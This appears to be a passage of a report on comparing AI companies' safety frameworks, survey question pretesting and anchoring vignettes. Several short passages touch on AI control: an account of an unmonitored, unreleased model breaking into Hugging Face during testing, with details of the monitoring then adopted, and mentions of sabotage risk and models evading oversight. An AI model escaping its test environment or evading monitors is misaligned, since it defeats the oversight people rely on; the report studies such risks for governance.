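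Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to compare with Anthropic's or OpenAI's because it classifies attackers by resources, while the other two start from skill. A trained virologist working alone has few resources but is not a novice. A model that only helped people like her might cross Google DeepMind's threshold without reaching the lower ones at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, so reaching it does not by itself show that a model is dangerous in biology.

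Meta and OpenAI both rate models "High" or "Critical", but the ratings have different meanings and consequences. OpenAI rates a model's capability, so the rating stays the same however good the safeguards are. It releases models it rates High once safeguards are in place, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. Under its 2025 framework, Meta does not release a model it rates High, but it could add safeguards, lower the rating to Moderate and then release the model. OpenAI's release of a model rated High therefore doesn't mean that Meta would have withheld an equally capable one.

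The baselines differ too. OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta asks whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack, which compares it with whatever else is available at the time. As public models improve, a new model adds less and less under Meta's test but more under OpenAI's.

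### When a threshold counts as reached

Two companies with identical thresholds could still disagree about whether a model had reached them. Before testing, OpenAI decides which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores that high, staff also consider attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities, and sometimes costly outside tests, before making what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment". In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, saying they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It now requires a well-argued case instead, and warns that companies may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is.

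A company may also treat a threshold as "reached" because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. OpenAI has done this without direct evidence that its models had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests failed to rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. A high rating may therefore reflect a capable model or an inconclusive test, and a company with poor tests will get more inconclusive results.

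In February 2026, Anthropic handled a similar doubt about a different risk in another way. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. If Anthropic had followed OpenAI's practice, it might have declared the threshold crossed, and someone counting crossed thresholds would then have recorded the opposite result for the same model and evidence.

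Readers can also mistake a company's recommendations for its promises. For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. For novel weapons, the recommendations would probably require security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level regardless of what its competitors do.

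Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on comparing safety efforts across companies, which these frameworks make difficult. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall efforts, "as far as we can tell", and delay its own models if necessary. To apply this commitment, Anthropic's staff would have to judge whether other companies' safeguards were stronger than theirs, partly from documents that use different terms.

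### Three words with several meanings

Anthropic alone uses the term "red-teaming" for at least four activities. In its current policy, the term covers looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and testing the company's own methods of auditing models for bad behaviour. The security plans it published in 2024 use the term for simulated attacks on its computer systems and, separately, on its buildings. OpenAI's governance framework mentions red-teaming by experts as evidence of what a model can do. Testers probe a model's abilities to learn how dangerous it is and attack its filters to learn whether they work, and a company could do a great deal of one kind of testing and none of the other.

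Michael Feffer and colleagues found similar variety in the published red-teaming exercises they reviewed for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The exercises differed in purpose, what the testers attacked, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what happened to the results.

Red-teaming can also be automated. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced in October that the company had completed its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" by building an automated system. Anthropic had aimed to match the combined findings of hundreds of participants in its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It compared the system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters from April to September. A count of human red-teamers, like the one OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, would leave this system out.

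Anthropic's policy sorts its measures into security, deployment safeguards and alignment, which concerns what the model itself is inclined to do. Encrypting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) therefore counts as security, although in everyday English it is also a safeguard. OpenAI's governance framework mostly uses the term "mitigations" and divides them into safety and security. If an index asked each company to list its safeguards, Anthropic's staff might leave out encryption and training against bad behaviour, while staff at other companies might include both.

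Readers also learn little from the word about how well a measure has to work. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Anthropic is somewhat more specific about the filters for its lower biological threshold, which must be at least as robust as the first version it deployed. This sets a minimum for Anthropic, but an outsider would need results from that first version to compare it with another company's filters.

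Several papers use "internal deployment" for a system that only the company that built it can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead use the term for models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety research, whether or not the public can use the same model. They chose this definition to include released models that do safety-critical work inside the company.

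| Use of a model | Only the developer can use it | It does privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes training code | Yes | Yes |
| A released model writes training code | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model summarises staff meetings | Yes | No |
| An unreleased model takes a hacking test | Probably | Probably not |

The last case matters because an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. It assigns sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to research and close monitoring to internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise discusses sandboxing during training and tests separately from sandboxing in internal deployments. If a company counts a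 model under test as research, it could truthfully say that it monitors every internal deployment while leaving that model unmonitored.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new system checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Another company could compare its own practice with these details, but not with a bare statement that OpenAI uses "monitoring".

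### One standard for twelve frameworks

An outside evaluator can compare frameworks that use different wording by writing one list of criteria and searching every framework for matching passages. Stelling and colleagues did this for 12 companies in December 2025. They derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process.

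Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so demands that no AI company has met only partly explain the low scores.

| Area | Median | Combining the best of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
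| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Vague wording lowered the scores. Anthropic received 75 per cent on having an executive responsible for risk because it described the post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 received 25 per cent each because they mentioned a related role without much detail. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders cannot use such wording to predict what a company will do or to check later whether it did what it promised.

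This is a sensible way to score commitments, but it doesn't make the thresholds equivalent. Suppose Alder promises to halt development if a model scores 50 on a test of biological skills, and Birch promises to halt at 90 on the same test. Both promises are measurable and could earn the same marks for clarity, but Birch's would allow a far more dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are.

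The researchers' choice of standard also influences the ranking. All six worked at SaferAI, a research organisation, and their benchmark was a framework from an earlier paper whose lead author was one of them, Siméon Campos. That framework favours fixing thresholds and countermeasures in advance. Anthropic now argues that lists of required controls for future models are too rigid, and prefers to state what a company must be able to show. A low mark on such a criterion can therefore reflect either an omission or a disagreement about method.

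Anthropic's score of 34 per cent was for a version of its safety framework that it has since replaced. The complete rewrite in February 2026 dropped the lists of controls for future levels, which might lower its score for specificity. The current version has detailed rules for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and a separate trust must approve their selection. These rules could raise its score for governance. The rewrite affected dozens of criteria, so nobody can work out the new score by adjusting the old one.

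### Standards for reporting a test

Another approach lets companies choose their tests but specifies what they must report about them. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published such a standard, STREAM, in 2025 for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Companies that follow it explain which threat a test is relevant to and what result would have indicated danger. They also report how they built and graded the test, how hard they tried to bring out the model's best performance, how the model performed, how people or other comparison groups performed, and how they reached their conclusion.

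Suppose a system card reports only that a model answered 60 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly. That result is alarming if specialists average 40 per cent on the same questions, but much less so if they average 90 per cent and the model had ten attempts at each question. A report that follows STREAM would let readers distinguish these cases. The standard does not require all companies to use the same test, and a company can report a weak test in full.

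Charnock and colleagues propose a similar list for internal deployment. Companies would state whether models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Another of their questions asks what share of a company's internal use of AI goes to internally deployed models, and lets the company measure this in computing operations, processor hours or tokens. If a company's large internal model and a small public one each produce half of all tokens, but the large one needs ten times as many operations per token, the internal model's share is 50 per cent in tokens and 91 per cent in operations (10/11). Two companies with identical patterns of use could therefore report very different figures if they chose different units.

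### Legal definitions

Laws can impose common terms, but the first laws to require these frameworks do not all use the same ones. California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

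The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, used a different term, "critical harm", and set a minimum of 100 people killed or seriously injured. An accident that killed 40 people and seriously injured 20 would have met California's definition but not this one. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act brought it close to California's law.

The EU's code of practice concerns "systemic risk". The AI Act's definition of this term sets no minimum number of victims and includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A campaign that used a model to swing an election without hurting anyone could count as harmful manipulation under the code, but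 it would not be a catastrophic risk under California law.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both California and the EU, and calls the risks covered by either "systemic". It uses the EU code's four risk categories, and its definition of loss of control combines the EU's idea of a model that people cannot direct or shut down with California's list of crimes. Using shared legal terms should make legally required frameworks more alike. But OpenAI's summary of the harm mentions "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. This probably does not change its obligations, since the document also refers to the legal definitions. Someone who relied on that summary would still misclassify an accident with 40 deaths if serious injuries brought the total above 50.

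The treatment of internal use differs more. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI says its framework applies to internal models "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. This wording seems to cover only that risk, which the law gives as one example. Internal use could also be dangerous when the model obeys every instruction, for example if an employee used an unreleased model to design a pathogen.

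In a footnote to its main policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and deals with legal definitions like California's in separate compliance documents. OpenAI likewise says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its governance framework. Each company therefore uses the term in two senses, so a fair comparison has to pair one company's legal document with the other's, or one voluntary policy with the other.

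Even the legal documents let companies set their own thresholds. California's law defines how much harm is catastrophic, but each developer decides which model capabilities make such harm likely enough to act on. The reports are no more uniform. Charnock and colleagues point out that California requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and the EU code requires a description of how a company uses its models, but neither specifies what to disclose about internal deployments. California's summaries go to a state office, so outsiders cannot see whether two companies meant the same thing by "internal use".

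Penalties for violating a framework may encourage vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a company that violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. If one company promises to report any breach within 24 hours and another promises to do so "as appropriate", a report after three days breaks the first promise but perhaps not the second, which gives the first company's lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

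## Cognitive pretesting and how it would work for AI safety questions

Most of the misreadings described so far emerged only after organisations had submitted their answers. Researchers can find some of them earlier through cognitive pretesting, in which they interview a few people like those who will receive the form to learn how each one understands the draft questions and arrives at an answer.

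### From research question to retest

The researchers first decide what they want to learn. The Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), a draft script for testing questions about business use of AI, starts with three aims: to learn whether respondents can answer as intended, which questions cause problems and how to fix them, and how long the form takes.

Next they recruit people who differ as much as possible, because the aim is to find problems rather than estimate how common they are. Each round usually has 5 to 15 interviews, according to a University of Michigan guide (2007).

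In the interview, the respondent thinks aloud while answering the draft question. When asked "Do you log all internal use of your models?", Alder's policy manager might say, "So, keeping the text. The gateway does that. I'd have to ask about the cluster." Her answer shows that she takes "log" to mean keeping the text and that she relies on colleagues to know about the cluster, which a ticked box would not show.

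Many people say much less, so the interviewer also uses probes. Researchers write some of these in advance, for words they suspect are unclear. The Census Bureau's script has several that suit almost any question, such as "What would you exclude?" Others follow up on something the person has just said. If Alder's manager mentions the cluster, the interviewer can ask whether an automated job there counts as "internal use". Planned probes make interviews easier to compare, while unplanned ones require a more skilled interviewer but can uncover problems nobody expected.

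Afterwards, the researchers summarise each interview in the same format and compare the summaries. They might find that four out of ten people took "log" to mean storing the text. Some researchers analyse interviews only to fix the questions. Others also describe what people mean by their answers, which helps whoever later interprets the results.

When the interviews reveal a problem with a question, the researchers reword it. Replacing "log" with "store the full text of" would exclude one of the two readings, but "keep a record of" would leave both open. The new wording may confuse people in some other way, so the researchers test it in another round of interviews.

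### What changes for organisations

Pretesting with businesses should often begin before any questions are drafted. *Qualitative Testing for Official Establishment Survey Questionnaires* (Bavdaž, Giesen and colleagues, 2019), which reviews the method and makes 19 recommendations, notes that researchers may first have to study what records businesses keep. An early visit to Alder would have shown that its gateway and cluster keep different records, and the question's writer could then have asked about each separately.

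Interviewing one person is often not enough, because that person may not know how colleagues understood their parts of the form. Bavdaž and colleagues recommend comparing what different people in the same business say.

They also recommend testing at the respondent's workplace, with the real form and records, because people often don't know what trouble they will have until they try to answer. Thinking aloud is impractical when an answer takes hours of searching, so researchers can instead watch part of the work and reconstruct the rest with the respondent afterwards. Many businesses keep notes for the next time they receive the same survey, and these can help with the reconstruction.

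Two interviewers often work together, one who knows the subject and one who knows the method. The subject expert understands the technical answers but may be tempted to help a struggling respondent, which would hide the problem with the question.

In the last stage, researchers interview people who have just completed the form, as Tuttle and colleagues did with the form on foreign-owned companies. These debriefings come too late to improve that year's answers, but they cover a reply that the organisation has actually approved and submitted. An early interview can reveal how Alder's manager reads "log", but researchers need a debriefing to learn that the lawyers deleted her comment.

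A pilot, by contrast, is a trial run of the whole form. The organisers look at how many people reply, how long they take and which questions they leave blank. Birch's "yes" on logging would look normal in a pilot, and Birch's engineer would have reported no problem even if asked for feedback, because the question hadn't confused him.

### How often statistical agencies do this

In 2016, Bavdaž and colleagues asked 232 national statistical institutes how they test business surveys, in the survey where some institutes misunderstood "coding". They obtained at least some information from 95 institutes. Of these, 90 ran business surveys, and 53 of those 90 (59 per cent) did some testing of this kind. The share among all institutes is probably lower, because institutes that test had more reason to reply.

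Only 32 gave answers complete and clear enough to analyse, and 23 of these were in Europe or North America. Even in this group, ten did not regularly use such methods when developing new questions. Half of those that gave a figure typically tested with ten businesses or fewer, mostly because they were short of time and money. Nineteen rarely or never checked businesses' records.

Nearly all of them usually adopted the changes their interviewers recommended. But 17 of the 28 that answered a further question rarely or never used other data to check whether the changes had improved the results.

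### The Census Bureau's question about AI

The US Census Bureau has published how it planned the tests of one of its questions and what happened when it later changed a few words. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups, with one group surveyed every two weeks. Replying is voluntary, and only about 10 to 15 per cent do.

From September 2023, the bureau asked each business whether it had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Allen (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the bureau chose this narrow wording to capture significant use, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write an advertisement was supposed to answer no.

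For 2025 the Census Bureau prepared a longer set of AI questions, called a supplement, to cover uses outside production. Its application to test them, *Generic Information Collection Request*, describes up to 30 interviews by video call or telephone, in two rounds of 15. Each would last no more than 45 minutes, and participants would not be paid. The bureau gave priority to businesses that had reported using AI, but planned to include a few that had not, to check that the questions also worked for them.

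Under the draft script, interviewers would begin by asking about the business and the respondent's role in it. The respondent would fill in the form online and then go through it again question by question. The general probes covered what the question meant in the respondent's own words, which records they would look at and whom they would consult. Others were specific to one question:

- For the main question on AI use, interviewers would ask what "Artificial Intelligence" meant to the respondent, whether a fuller definition would help, and what period they had in mind.
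- For a list of activities from sales to legal work, they would ask what "business functions" meant and whether any were missing.
- For a question on how many tasks AI had taken over from employees, they would ask what "a small number", "a moderate number" and "a large number" meant.

The bureau also built a check into the order of the questions. One asked whether employees had used AI for any work-related task, and the next asked the same about generative AI, naming products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. If people answered no to the first question, interviewers would show them the second and ask whether it changed their answer. If it did, the first question had not brought to mind tools they were already using.

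At the end of the call, respondents would say whether someone else in the business could have answered better, and whether they would have checked records or asked colleagues if they had not been on the phone.

The interviews ended on 20 June 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025). The bureau then replaced an older question about AI applications with one on techniques and one on business functions, hoping to make the concepts clearer. It used the tests to estimate that the form would take 20 minutes.

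The main question in the draft script still used the phrase "in producing goods or services". When the survey resumed on 17 November 2025 after a government shutdown, the bureau had replaced this with "in any of its business functions". These documents do not show whether the interviews led to the change. The rates before and after it come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and from Nathan Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026) reviews the survey, and an earlier article by Goldschlag compares the two wordings.

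| Time | Wording | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| February 2026 | Any business function | 18% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |

Growth in AI use explains little of the jump from 10 to 17.3 per cent. Allen reports that the rate under the old wording rose by 3.9 points in the year to September, or 0.075 points a week. The last round with the old wording and the first with the new one were eight weeks apart, so growth at that pace would have added 0.6 points. Even growth three times as fast would account for less than 2 of the 7.3 points.

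Chance is not a good explanation either, because each round brings in about 20,000 replies. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) averages four rounds on each side of the change and still finds rates of about 10 and 18 per cent. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) confirms that both rounds came from the same yearly sample and that the weighting did not change.

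The bureau also began collecting the AI supplement that day. Businesses interested in AI may have been more willing to complete a form that was largely about it. But the rate did not fall back after the supplement ended on 8 February 2026, so the supplement probably had little to do with the jump. The bureau could have isolated the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of one round, but its methodology mentions no such experiment.

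The new wording therefore probably accounts for six or more of the roughly seven points. It also changed comparisons between industries. According to Allen's figures, the rate rose by 7.5 points in manufacturing, from about 5 to 12 per cent, and by 10.6 points in professional services, from about 23 to 33 per cent. Professional firms went from being nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to being less than three times as likely.

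The two figures differ partly because one covers use in production and the other covers use anywhere in the business. But the supplement suggests that respondents had also applied the old wording inconsistently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the replies, lists production among the functions in which businesses were least likely to use AI. Of the businesses that used AI, 41 per cent used it in IT, the third most common function, so a smaller share must have used it in production. That is less than 7.4 per cent of all businesses (0.41 × 0.18), yet 10 per cent had reported using AI in production in September. Some of them were probably counting uses that they would put under another function if given a list. For example, a law firm that drafts contracts with AI is producing a service, but it might tick "legal and compliance".

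The broader question may still miss much AI use. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, more than the 18 per cent that reported using it in a business function. European statistical offices name eight AI technologies and ask whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and four other economists estimate from the European pattern that about 34 per cent of American firms would have reported some use in early 2025. Half that share reported use when asked the new American question. The economists suggest that a list of technologies may remind respondents of uses that one general question does not.

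### What the interviews miss

Thirty interviews could have revealed that a firm using AI only for marketing would answer no to the old question, but not that such answers accounted for about seven percentage points. The people in a cognitive test are too few and too deliberately chosen to represent all businesses.

They may also be too few to find the problems. For *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings*, Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006) reworded 60 questions from major surveys so that each should cause trouble. Ten interviewers then conducted 90 cognitive interviews with members of the public and found 210 different problems. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of different sizes from the 90 interviews. Samples of five interviews revealed 46 problems on average, samples of 15 revealed 93, and samples of 50 revealed 169.

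The counts would be lower for an undamaged form, and small groups did find a large share of the problems that experts rated most harmful. But they missed some serious ones, and a research team can easily stop too early. One statistical institute told Bavdaž and colleagues that after five businesses "the same things keep on coming up". In the experiment, five interviews found 46 different problems a total of 68 times, so interviewers were already hearing repeats when more than three quarters of the problems were still undiscovered.

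Blair and Conrad (2011) give a formula for this in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*. If a problem occurs in a share *p* of interviews, and the interviewer notices it in a share *d* of those cases, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* interviews is

1 − (1 − *d* × *p*)ⁿ.

The table assumes that interviewers notice a problem half the time it occurs.

| Interviews | Problem affects half of respondents | Problem affects one in ten |
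|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 23% |
| 15 | 99% | 54% |
| 30 | over 99% | 79% |

Reaching 95 per cent for the rarer problem would take 59 interviews. The value of *d* is likely to be low for the misreadings that matter most when comparing companies. Blair and Conrad point out that someone who doesn't understand a question gets stuck, which is easy to notice, while someone who misunderstands it answers without hesitation.

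Different teams also find different problems. In 2004, DeMaio and Landreth compared three teams that had tested the same household questionnaire. Blair and Conrad cite this study as evidence that the method's reliability is "not especially high", along with others that compared separate samples or had different people analyse the same interviews. All the teams may still have been right, because two teams that each found a random 46 of 210 real problems would have only about ten in common. DeMaio and Landreth concluded that listening to recordings of the interviews was well worth the extra time. However, of the 29 institutes that told Bavdaž and colleagues how they document interviews, 12 rarely or never had a recording or transcript.

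Evidence is mixed on whether the problems that pretests predict appear in real survey data. Blair and Conrad cite three studies in which problems found in small pretests recurred in the actual survey when nobody corrected them. In 2012, Ting Yan, Frauke Kreuter and Roger Tourangeau evaluated 15 questions using expert reviews, cognitive interviews and statistical measures of quality. The results often differed on which questions were worst, although those from the cognitive interviews matched the estimates of validity fairly well. A team that relied only on interviews might therefore fix different questions from a team that relied on experts.

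These findings are a reason to combine interviews with other methods, and to be wary of a questionnaire that has "passed" its pretest. They are a weaker reason to skip interviews altogether, since even a handful tends to find the most common problems. The research is mostly about households, so it is uncertain how well the numbers apply to companies.

### A test plan for the question on outside testing

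It is unclear whether anyone has tested an AI safety questionnaire in this way. The published overview of the first Hiroshima pilot does not show whether the OECD asked participants what they took each question to mean. A lack of published results would be weak evidence that no such testing took place, because only three of the institutes that Bavdaž and colleagues studied regularly presented their test results to outsiders.

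The following illustrative plan has not been carried out. It concerns the AI Safety Index question on whether, before releasing a model, a company commissioned tests for dangerous capabilities from independent organisations with "no financial/governance ties" to it.

The researchers would first visit two or three companies to learn who holds the relevant information. One team may know who tested the model, while another department keeps the contracts and payment records. They would then interview about ten people in different roles, including evaluation staff, the policy staff who usually fill in such forms and the lawyers who approve them. Each person would answer the question without help and then explain how they arrived at their answer. The researchers would ask more specific questions only after that, because asking about fees too early would suggest that fees matter.

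| Part of the question | Possible readings | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | Hired; invited; merely gave access to | "How did these testers come to examine the model?" |
| No financial ties | No shares or loans; no fees; nothing of value, including free use of the model | "What did the testers receive from you?" |
| No governance ties | No shared directors; no control over the report | "Who could have changed or stopped their report?" |
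| Dangerous capabilities | What the model can do; whether its safeguards hold; any safety check | "What were they trying to find out?" |
| The model | The released version; an earlier one; a close relative | "Which version did they have?" |
| Before release | Before the public launch; before the first customer; before use by staff | "Which date were you thinking of?" |

To analyse the interviews, the researchers would set each person's tick beside the facts that emerged later. The clearest sign of a faulty question would be two people who described similar arrangements and ticked different boxes. Suppose one respondent ticked yes after paying a contractor a fee, and another ticked no for the same reason. The researchers could then ask for the facts instead:

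> Which organisations outside your company examined [model and version] before its public launch on [date]? Please include any that you paid. For each one, state:
>
> a. whether it studied the model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards or something else;
>
> b. how many days its staff spent on the work;
>
> c. whether it had the released version or an earlier one;
>
> d. whether it received a fee, expenses, free use of the model or nothing;
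>
> e. whether either organisation owns part of the other or has a seat on its board;
>
> f. whether it could publish its findings without your approval.
>
> If there were none, write "none". If you do not know a detail, write "not known".

The index's compilers could then apply one definition of independence to every company's reply. Readers who disagreed with that definition could apply their own, which they can't do when a company only ticks a box.

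A second round of interviews would probably find new problems. A company may know how long a tester had access but not how many days the tester's staff worked. "Safeguards" could mean filters to one respondent and security against theft to another. The longer question also asks for more details that the lawyers could delete, so the researchers would have to find out which of the six details companies would release. If most refused to disclose fees, it might be better to ask only whether the company had paid.

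### Test subjects who will later fill in the form

Nearly everyone suited to test this question works for a company that will later have to answer it. Statistical agencies also test with future respondents, but they have thousands of businesses to choose from. One institute told Bavdaž and colleagues that it never used the same business twice in a project and could use more than a hundred businesses for a complex survey. An index of nine companies would run out of new companies to test with in the first round.

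AI companies also have more to gain from how a question is worded. A bakery gains nothing by persuading the Census Bureau to define AI broadly, but a company that pays its testers would benefit if paid testers counted as "independent". Its employee might call a strict definition confusing when the real objection is that the company doesn't meet it. The interview also gives the company advance notice of the question and time to prepare a flattering answer. An employee who expects the researchers to pass on what they hear may give the company's official position instead of thinking aloud.

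Other test subjects could help with part of the pretesting. Staff at testing organisations know how these arrangements work, and some former employees know how a company answers questionnaires, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. AI developers too small for the index have similar records on a smaller scale. All of these subjects can show whether "financial ties" is ambiguous, but not how a leading company's departments would put together a reply, which Bavdaž and colleagues consider essential to a realistic test.

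The researchers would need the companies themselves for that, but they could reduce the conflict of interest. A university team could conduct the interviews, keep the recordings and give the index's compilers only its findings about the wording. All nine companies could receive the draft on the same day, so that none had an advantage. The team could also list misunderstandings separately from objections to the definition, and use only the misunderstandings to judge whether a question was clear.

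A small population also has the advantage that researchers could interview someone at every company in the index, whereas the formula for finding problems assumes a few interviews drawn from a large population. They would then miss a misreading at a single company only if that company refused the interview or the interviewer failed to notice the misreading.

Debriefing companies about answers they have already published avoids much of the conflict, because a company can't improve a past score by explaining what it meant. The compilers could ask Google whether it had regarded payments to testers as financial ties, and ask Meta whether it had regarded its stake in Scale AI as one. Staff might still defend what they wrote, but the compilers could print the explanations beside the old answers so that readers would know which of the four companies that ticked yes had meant the same thing.

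## Testing whether answers mean the same across organisations

Two companies can understand a question the same way and still answer it differently, because one is stricter about what deserves a high rating. Cognitive interviews can reveal this difference but not measure its size. Statistical methods can measure it and sometimes correct for it, though some need far more companies than an AI index covers.

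### Equal practice, unequal answers

A question has measurement equivalence if the same answer stands for the same level of practice in every organisation. Write η for an organisation's true level of practice and Y for its answer. Equivalence then requires, for every possible answer *k* and every level η,

P(Y = *k* | η, organisation) = P(Y = *k* | η).

In words, among organisations with the same level of practice, the chance of each answer does not depend on which organisation is answering.

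Many survey questions offer ordered answers, such as "in progress", "substantially implemented" and "fully implemented". A respondent has an impression of the true level, which includes some random error ε, and converts it into an answer by means of cut points, the levels at which one answer gives way to the next. Organisation *i* gives answer *k* when

τᵢ,ₖ₋₁ < ηᵢ + εᵢ ≤ τᵢ,ₖ,

where the τs are that organisation's own cut points. Suppose practice runs from 0 to 100, and both Alder and Birch are at 75. Alder's staff say "fully" only above 90, while Birch's say it above 70. Alder then answers "substantially" and Birch "fully", although their practice is the same.

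Survey researchers call this differential item functioning. The term comes from educational testing, where a question has this fault if equally able pupils have unequal chances of answering it correctly.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state but report the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans for the same diseases. Ranking the three populations by self-reported health would put Bihar first and the United States last.

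### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed asking respondents to rate themselves and several fictional people, each described in a few sentences. These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Every respondent rates the same fictional people, so systematic differences in those ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

Researchers tried this in 2002 with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Respondents rated how much influence they had over whether the government dealt with issues they cared about, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, at one extreme, supported a candidate who had promised to fix the problem and was about to win an election. Moses, at the other, could not vote and suffered in silence.

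Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted their long-ruling party out of office. Adjusting for the vignette answers reversed this result. Chinese respondents used "a little say" to describe much lower levels of influence, and 40 per cent of them rated themselves below Moses, a character in the vignettes. In a statistical model that also allowed for age, sex and education, the adjustment moved Chinese respondents from 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans to 0.36 below.

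No direct measurement of political influence exists, so this correction is convincing mainly because it agrees with what everyone knows about the two countries. King and colleagues had a better check for eyesight, because some respondents to surveys in China and Slovakia took an eye-chart test as well as rating their own vision. The test showed considerably worse eyesight in China than in Slovakia, the self-ratings showed practically no difference, and the ratings corrected with vignettes agreed with the test.

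### Two companies and three fictional ones

Suppose the compilers of an index ask Alder and Birch to rate how well they have implemented their safety frameworks, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The compilers also ask them to rate three fictional companies, each with a framework of ten equally important safeguards. Larch has three of its safeguards working, Maple has six and Oak has nine.

| Company rated | Alder's rating | Birch's rating |
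|---|---|---|
| Larch (3 of 10) | 1 | 2 |
| Maple (6 of 10) | 2 | 5 |
| Oak (9 of 10) | 4 | 5 |
| Itself | 3 | 4 |
| **Itself, recoded** | **5** | **3** |

Birch leads by 4 to 3 on the self-ratings, but its staff are also much more generous to Maple. To correct for this, the index's compilers discard the original numbers and record only where each company placed itself among the fictional ones:

1. Below Larch
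2. Equal to Larch
3. Between Larch and Maple
4. Equal to Maple
5. Between Maple and Oak
6. Equal to Oak
7. Above Oak

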